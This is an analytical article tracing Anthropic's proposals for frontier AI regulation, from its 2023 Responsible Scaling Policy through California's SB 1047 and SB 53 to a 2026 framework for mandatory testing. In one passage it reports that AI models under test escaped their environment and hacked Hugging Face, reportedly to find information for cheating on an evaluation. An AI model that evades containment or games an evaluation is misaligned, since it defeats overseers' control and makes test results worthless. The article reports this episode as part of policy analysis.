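# Anthropic's policy agenda for frontier AI regulation and transparency

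## 2023–2024: the Responsible Scaling Policy and the letters on California's SB 1047

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models, which are frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Anthropic also lobbies for laws that would bind the companies building these models, including itself. Its proposals began in 2024 with comments on a California bill, and by 2026 it was calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models. The proposals deal mainly with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

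### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic drew much of what it later told legislators from its experience with rules it had written for itself. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023) set out a series of "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

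The policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability threshold, and the company may not continue without them. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are too unreliable for these to matter in practice. A model reaches level 3 if access to it substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people can already find in search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a list of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and operate without human help. At level 3, the company must have experts try intensively to draw out dangerous behaviour before release. The company must also secure the model's weights (its numerical parameters) well enough that criminals are unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic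 promised to pause training or delay deployment if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

Anthropic had not yet defined level 4. It committed to doing so before training any level 3 model, and compared the whole exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

No outside body could enforce the policy. Anthropic set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and could change the text, as it did in October 2024 when it issued a revised *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had by then adopted similar plans, and sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. Legislators had to decide whether to require such plans by law and, if so, who should judge whether a plan was good enough.

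### SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1. In the Assembly, trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that they broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow.

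Anthropic was responding to the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, as well as heavily modified versions of those models. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something of comparable gravity. The protocol also had to specify which tests and results would be enough to give that assurance.

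The bill would create a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance, review developers' annual certifications of compliance and advise the attorney general on possible violations. Developers would have to consider the guidance, have a senior officer sign each certification under penalty of perjury, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, undergo a yearly outside audit.

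The dispute with Anthropic centred on pre-harm enforcement, legal action against a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. Under the July text, the attorney general could sue over any violation. From 2026 a court could, without proof of harm, fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. A court could order the harshest remedies, shutting down or deleting a model, only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

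### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic gave its position in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's lead on state and local policy, signed it under the heading "support if amended". Anthropic (2024) would commit to supporting SB 1047 only if legislators made all of its proposed changes; if they made only some, it "may or may not" support it.

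In the letter, Anthropic said plainly that some kind of law was needed, because it did not think the private sector had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier developers should have a protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. It objected to the state holding protocols to a standard in advance. Anthropic argued that this approach might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. As evidence, it said that its senior staff, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. It argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily settle on the wrong requirements and then fine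 companies for departing from them.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went in it. The state could act before any harm occurred if a developer had no protocol, did not implement it, or made materially false statements about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor protocol had materially contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause it.

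That last point departs from how the law treats most tools. No court would blame a laptop manufacturer because a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that. Anthropic reasoned that an AI developer can train its model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The claim that nobody yet knew the best practices is plausible, and the company's own rewriting of its policy barely a year after adopting it fits the claim. It is less clear that liability could substitute for regulation. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns or has insured, and a large enough catastrophe would cost far more, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Anthropic also counted it as an advantage that developers who doubted catastrophic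 risk could choose to take no precautions "at their own peril", although most of that peril would fall on other people. A court would still have to decide whether a protocol was good enough, a question Anthropic thought premature for an agency, but the court would know what had gone wrong and what other developers had done.

The bill's supporters were more suspicious of the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If they are right, letting developers decide what their protocols contain gives the most freedom to the companies that least deserve it.

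### The August amendments

On 15 August the bill passed the Appropriations Committee with substantial amendments. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic was not the only influence. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener had also promised in June, a month before Anthropic's letter, to keep working on the enforcement and whistleblower provisions.

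The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text, which the California Legislature (2024) passed at the end of August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains most of the changes point by point.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Confine pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Largely met: fines on developers for safety violations only after harm or where there is an imminent risk; injunctions still possible for any violation |
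| Let the quality of the protocol count towards "reasonable care" | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but the existing Government Operations Agency took over its main duties |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Met, with full access for the attorney general on request |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Met |
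| Count a modified model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: a $10 million threshold, alongside the existing FLOP threshold |
| Require secure storage of a model's weights in place of deletion | Partly met: the text no longer names deletion or shutdown as a remedy |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol, and to direct employees | Mostly refused: wider grounds and contractors' staff stay in, with lighter duties for contractors |
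| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Refused: still 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Refused |

The bill's audit provisions became stricter. The July text would have started audits in 2028, with the Frontier Model Division offering guidance on how to conduct them. The final text moved the start up to 2026 and required the Government Operations Agency to write binding regulations for the auditors.

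### One skipped test under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, then releases it in 2026 without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The three schemes differ most if the release causes no harm.

Under the July bill, the developer has probably already broken the law, because it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm. The attorney general can sue, and the court can fine the developer up to $20 million, or up to $60 million for a repeat violation. The court cannot order the model's deletion without harm or an imminent risk.

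Under Anthropic's proposal, whether the state can act against a developer that skips a test depends on what the developer promised. If its published protocol included the test, the state can act because the developer failed to implement the protocol, or because it falsely claimed to have run the test. If the protocol never mentioned the test, the state can do nothing unless a catastrophe is imminent. By promising less, a developer could therefore reduce its exposure to enforcement before any harm occurs, and only public embarrassment and the prospect of later liability would discourage this.

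The final bill still required the assessment, so omitting it would still have been a violation, but it would not have carried a fine. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, in effect an order to run the test. According to Calvin, California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so success was far from certain. The annual auditor would also have had to record the omission in a report that the developer had to publish with limited redactions. Even a developer that published no protocol at all would have faced a possible injunction but no civil penalty, unless harm or imminent risk followed. Failure to publish a protocol was one of the few failures for which Anthropic wanted to keep pre-harm enforcement.

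Now suppose that a terrorist uses the model to make a weapon, causing mass casualties and $600 million in damage. The July bill allows the same $20 million fine, plus damages, possibly punitive damages, and an order to shut down or delete the model. Under Anthropic's scheme, the missing test is evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care, and the developer shares liability for the attack if the gap materially contributed to it. The final bill combines the two by keeping the fine and the damages and having the court weigh the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risk. None of these factors is conclusive. In all three cases, the damages would be far larger than the fine.

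### The letter of 21 August

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom six days after the amendments and said the new bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. In the letter's most quoted sentence, Anthropic (2024) judged the bill so improved that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it added in the next sentence that "we are not certain of this".

Amodei saw three benefits in SB 1047. It would require developers to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, at a time when some had none and nothing prevented the others from misleading the public. It would make liability depend on the quality of those protocols. It would also give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. Compliance looked feasible for a company like Anthropic, and the thresholds largely exempted smaller companies.

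He still worried mostly that other parts of the bill could bring back enforcement before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency could not dictate the content of a protocol, but it could bind the auditors, who had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its open-ended language on reasonable care. The attorney general could also still seek injunctions before any harm. Anthropic repeated its complaints about whistleblower protections, identity checks on buyers of computing power and the deadline for incident reports. It expected all these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

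In the second half of the letter, which matters more for what came later, Amodei argued that AI was advancing so fast that regulation was urgent, but that for the same reason nobody knew what the rules should require. He favoured adaptable regulation for the time being, with outside auditors, incentives, or a requirement that developers have a safety process, without the law specifying its content. Prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars could make more sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". That would be between August 2026 and August 2027, and in 2026 Anthropic did call for an agency with the power to block models. However, in the same letter Anthropic estimated that the potential for serious misuse was one to three years away, so by its own estimates the danger could arrive before the rules were ready.

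Amodei also addressed whether a state should legislate at all. He thought national security risks belonged in theory with the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI, by contrast, argued in its four-page letter opposing the bill that the matter should be handled federally. The post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, by a supporter of the bill, described this as the letter's one real criticism.

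### Reactions

Wiener presented the changes as proof that innovation and safety were compatible. He had reason to be conciliatory, since the bill still needed votes and a signature. Other supporters of regulation were less enthusiastic. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog listed looser legal liability among the changes that came from Anthropic's recommendations, and regretted that the bill no longer let the attorney general sue for negligence before a catastrophe. It accepted, though, that the bill's basic framework had survived.

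Supporters also disagreed about how much backing they had received. A supporter wrote in *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that Anthropic "dithered" over the earlier version but eventually supported the bill. That is a generous reading of the August letter. July's subject line included "support if amended", but August's gave only the bill's number and its author's name, and Amodei did not ask the governor to sign in the letter. Still, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and among the large developers only Elon Musk's xAI backed it more openly. Anthropic made a real but hedged contribution by telling the governor that the benefits of a law that would cover the company probably outweighed the costs.

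Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill after it was amended. He told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". In his view, they might "appease a couple of leading AI companies" while ignoring the concerns of universities and open-source developers.

Industry opponents objected to the bill as a whole. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments, that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. On the day of the amendments, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, also listed Nancy Pelosi as an opponent. In July, Anthropic had blamed much of the opposition on provisions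 outside the bill's core safety measures and hoped that removing them would broaden support. The amendments removed several of those provisions, but most of the large developers still opposed the bill.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August, and the Senate passed it the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September.

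In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

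Newsom's objections differed from Anthropic's. The company had accepted a threshold based on cost and computing power, and Amodei had told the governor that it rightly spared smaller developers. The concessions Anthropic won on enforcement therefore did little to address Newsom's stated reasons. Newsom and Amodei did agree that regulation must keep pace with the technology and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. Newsom also wrote that "proactive guardrails" were needed and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. That position seems closer to the July bill than to the deterrence Anthropic had proposed instead.

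Senator Scott Wiener called the veto of SB 1047 "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom then convened a working group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047, which was harsher criticism than Amodei had given Newsom in August 2024.

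## October 2024–2025: the case for targeted regulation, the transparency framework and SB 53

On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic described what it considered a good law in *The case for targeted regulation*. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026, and warned that the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast".

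### The argument of October 2024

Anthropic based the deadline on how quickly models were improving. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, the scores Anthropic cited rose from 1.96 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, they rose from 38.8 per cent in November 2023 to 77.3 per cent in September 2024, close to human experts' 81.2 per cent. Anthropic's testers found that models could already help with many tasks involved in cyberattacks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they thought models still gave little help beyond what existing software and the internet offered, but that this extra help was growing fast.

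Those scores are now out of date, and even in 2024 they were indirect evidence. A model that can repair software can't necessarily break into a company, and answering chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon. The forecast has held up well on cyberattacks, however. Anthropic warned in about late 2023 that serious risks could arrive within two to three years, and in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing hacked another company.

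The company offered its Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for regulation and asked for three things. The first was transparency. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and the results of risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some way to verify what they published. The second was an incentive to make the frameworks good, because otherwise companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Anthropic left the mechanism open. Regulators might list the threats a framework had to address, compare the frameworks and press developers that lagged behind, or set the standards a framework must meet. Anthropic included this last option even though it had objected three months earlier to California holding developers' plans to a standard in advance. The third was simplicity and focus, because burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the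 effort to prevent catastrophes.

Anthropic also argued for regulating models rather than their uses. Legislators cannot list in advance everything people might do with a general-purpose chatbot sold to the public. The model is also the easiest thing to track, because training it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. The company conceded that distinctions by use might make more sense for products that other businesses build on a model.

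In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters just as much, and that frontier developers cannot do it alone. The two positions are compatible if they concern different harms. For example, industry regulators do not monitor people who ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen, while a developer's tests will not reveal that a hospital is using a model carelessly.

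Anthropic wanted the law to be neutral between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and to regulate both according to measured risk. The law should push developers to address any special dangers of open weights, such as users retraining a model on new data. Neutral rules could still burden open models more, because a developer cannot add filters to copies already downloaded or withdraw them, as a company that runs its own model can. A fair test would have to measure what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

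### The framework of July 2025

On 7 July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) turned the company's principles into a specific proposal that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. The rules would apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic invited start-ups to comment on the thresholds and gave examples it had discussed internally: annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending.

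A covered developer would have to write what the proposal called a "Secure Development Framework", explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks. These would have to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. The minimum list did not include cyberattacks, which had been prominent in Anthropic's argument the previous October. The developer would publish the framework on its website, with sensitive information redacted, and certify that it was complying. It would also publish a system card with each model, summarising the tests, results and safeguards, and update the card after any substantial revision.

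Finally, the law would forbid developers from lying about their compliance. Anthropic wanted this ban partly to protect whistleblowers. Existing laws, including California's, generally protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct. If a company voluntarily promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, then skips a test and claims to have run it, an employee who tells the authorities may have exposed nothing illegal and may have no protection. Under the proposed ban, the false claim would itself be illegal, so existing protections would cover the employee. This would not require a new whistleblower law, but it would not help an employee who sees a danger the company has not lied about.

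Anthropic had dropped most of the second element of its 2024 proposal. A developer's framework had to cover certain threats, which was one of the mechanisms Anthropic had suggested, but no one would judge whether the measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that agreed safety standards could take "months to years" to develop, while evaluation methods went out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do harm. Disclosure would meanwhile show policymakers whether they needed to go further. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against liability or a regulator that compares frameworks and challenges the worst of them. In October 2024 Anthropic had favoured incentives flexible enough to change as practice improved.

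The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that legislators in several states had also shifted their attention from liability to transparency after the fight over SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

Senator Scott Wiener announced on 9 July, two days after Anthropic published its proposal, that he would expand his new bill, SB 53, into a transparency law. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. Their June report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The timing is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic shaped the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, four months before Anthropic's deadline ran out.

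SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

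SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. As Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains, the framework must cover recognised standards, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. The law lets developers decide what their frameworks say on these topics. A developer may even weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

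Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in it. A system card can meet this requirement, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any risks from models it uses internally. These are usually due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Anthropic's July proposal did not include this requirement, although a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

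| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Largest developers; example thresholds of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Disclosure | Published framework, self-certification, system cards | Published framework, a report with each new model, confidential summaries on internal use |
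| Incidents | No reporting duty | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Existing law, triggered by the ban on false statements | Ban on false statements, plus specific protection for staff who work on safety incidents |
| Penalties | No amount given | Up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the attorney general |

SB 53 requires more than Anthropic proposed in most rows of the table, but its coverage is narrower in one respect. A laboratory that spends billions on research and sells almost nothing would be exempt from SB 53's main duties, but would meet Anthropic's example threshold for research spending.

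The whistleblower provisions drew criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. SB 53's own protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who learn of a breach of SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, by the route Anthropic had described in July, so the narrowing most affects those who see a serious danger but no breach.

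Under SB 53, if a developer's framework promises to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer releases the model without doing so, the state can seek a penalty before any harm occurs. The final version of SB 1047 would not have allowed this. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. If the framework doesn't promise the test, the developer can skip it and need only be truthful about the assessments it did carry out.

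### The endorsement and the laws that followed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, shortly before the legislature's final votes, and this time it plainly encouraged California to pass the bill. It argued that without a legal duty, developers might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also acknowledged that the bill would formalise practices that it and several rivals already followed. The endorsement therefore committed Anthropic to little new work, though the company accepted legal penalties for breaking its own promises.

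Anthropic asked for three improvements. It worried that a threshold based on FLOP alone might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. Earlier drafts came close to the last request by letting the attorney general revise key definitions, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. None of Anthropic's requests would have set a minimum standard for the frameworks.

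Anthropic supported similar rules elsewhere. In July 2025 it said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It also supported New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, and Illinois's SB 315. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same deadline Anthropic had tried to lengthen in SB 1047. The laws are broadly similar, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers developments through June 2026, found that states and countries still disagreed on scope and key definitions.

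To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it. Anthropic said the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. This is true of commitments in a company's compliance document, but those that appear only in its voluntary policy are much easier to drop.

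### The first year

Disclosure can improve safety only if outsiders can check what a company publishes and somebody can act on what they find. SB 53's first year offers some evidence on both points.

OpenAI also ended up with two documents. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, in which it committed to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. It assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied.

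Whoever is right, the Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a promise and the law had made it binding, which supports Anthropic's case. The episode also illustrates the main objection to that case. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, told Nolan and Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." If OpenAI had promised no tiers, it would have had none to omit. SB 53 therefore rewards developers for promising less, as Anthropic's alternative to SB 1047 would have done. Anthropic itself had identified this problem in October 2024, but neither its July proposal nor SB 53 solved it.

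The incident rules did worse in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cited Politico's report that none of this triggered the California law.

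SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI because of how it defines a "critical safety incident". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the term as covering harm from a catastrophic risk, theft or alteration of a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that increases catastrophic risk. The state said that a break-in that injured nobody did not qualify, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Near misses are often the most useful warnings a regulator can get, and the public learned of these because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

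Europe may have a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and suggests this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear.

California sued OpenAI over the hack in November 2026, alleging a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards under pressure from the embarrassing event, which it had disclosed voluntarily. Publicity can evidently change a developer's behaviour, though in this case it did not result from SB 53.

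Defenders of SB 53 give it a more modest purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way out of a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed. In the report's view, the law should produce evidence for better policy later. The report still recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute by John Bailey, a more distant observer, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

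So far, the law has a mixed record as a source of evidence. It gave outsiders published commitments to check, but it did not capture the year's most informative failures. Some of its effects are hard to see from outside because the summaries on internal use are confidential and the state's first annual report on safety incidents is not due until 1 January 2027.

In September 2026, without waiting for that report, Newsom ordered new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described them as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from his office, announced the resulting recommendations, which would widen incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Under them, the state would also set baseline standards for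 all AI companies, so a developer could no longer comply by following its own weak plan.

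## 2026: from disclosure to mandatory testing and a power to block models

Anthropic was already asking for more than disclosure when Newsom ordered new safety plans in September 2026. Its legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would let a government agency fine developers for skipping safety tests and, in some versions, stop them from releasing models. By the end of November, Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training as well.

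### Why transparency no longer sufficed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the proposal, Amodei defended the earlier approach as right for its time. He returned to the company's 2024 argument that it was too early to know what the rules should require, and added that Anthropic had repeatedly seen premature rules go wrong in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. When a list of requirements is rigid, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Laws are also harder to rewrite than company policies. Disclosure was supposed to produce the evidence for narrower and better rules later.

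Amodei thought that time had come with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He believed the model proved that frontier models could endanger banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He thought biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. He now compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed regulating them roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates flying. Developers would have to submit models to testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

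Mythos Preview is good evidence about cyberattacks, but Amodei was still forecasting the risks from biology and autonomy, as he had been in 2024, and he referred readers to an earlier essay for both. He argued, reasonably, against waiting, because Congress can take several years to act and AI changes enormously in that time. Legislators who require equally strong evidence for every risk will act too late on most of them.

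The framework is less strict than the aviation comparison suggests. A manufacturer needs the regulator's approval of an airliner's design before passengers fly in it, whereas under the framework a developer could release a model without approval. The agency could intervene if the required reports or evaluations were missing, inadequate or alarming. Anthropic was still asking for much stricter regulation than the Trump administration, whose executive order of June 2026 relied on voluntary review. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental move towards a greater role for government.

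### What the framework would require

Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The 2025 proposal also listed chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not offensive cyber operations.

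Developers would still publish a safety framework and system cards, and certify each year that they were following the framework. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The report would estimate the danger that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's standard is that someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who knows everything the developer knows, so a report with the crucial evidence redacted would fail.

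Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial stake in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the most capable models and question the developer. It would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, and the developer could restrict what the evaluator published only to protect confidential information.

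Companies will prefer evaluators who ask little of them, a danger Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay evaluators so that none depended on a particular client. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer. But Anthropic offers most of these measures as possibilities, and without them developers would choose their own evaluators.

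Developers would have to protect model weights and the rest of their development systems from outsiders and their own staff. They would also have to regularly hire or assign people to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses those people found and whether the developers had fixed them.

The agency could seek civil penalties from a developer that failed to run a required evaluation, publish a safety framework or report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, although Anthropic suggests no rate. The law would also ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance.

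Anthropic was less definite about blocking models. It said there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but offered legislators a range of options and suggested they could start with a lighter version. In the main option, the agency could act in four situations: the developer had not completed and published the required documents, its evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

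To limit these powers, legislators could make the agency go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders when catastrophe is imminent. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk and require it to treat equally capable models alike. Developers could challenge its decisions through expedited judicial review.

### A developer that SB 53 misses

Anthropic's framework would cover a company that has trained its largest model with 3×10^25 FLOP and earns $700 million a year, all of it from AI. California's SB 53 would not cover it, even though its revenue exceeds $500 million, because the law's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the compute the company used.

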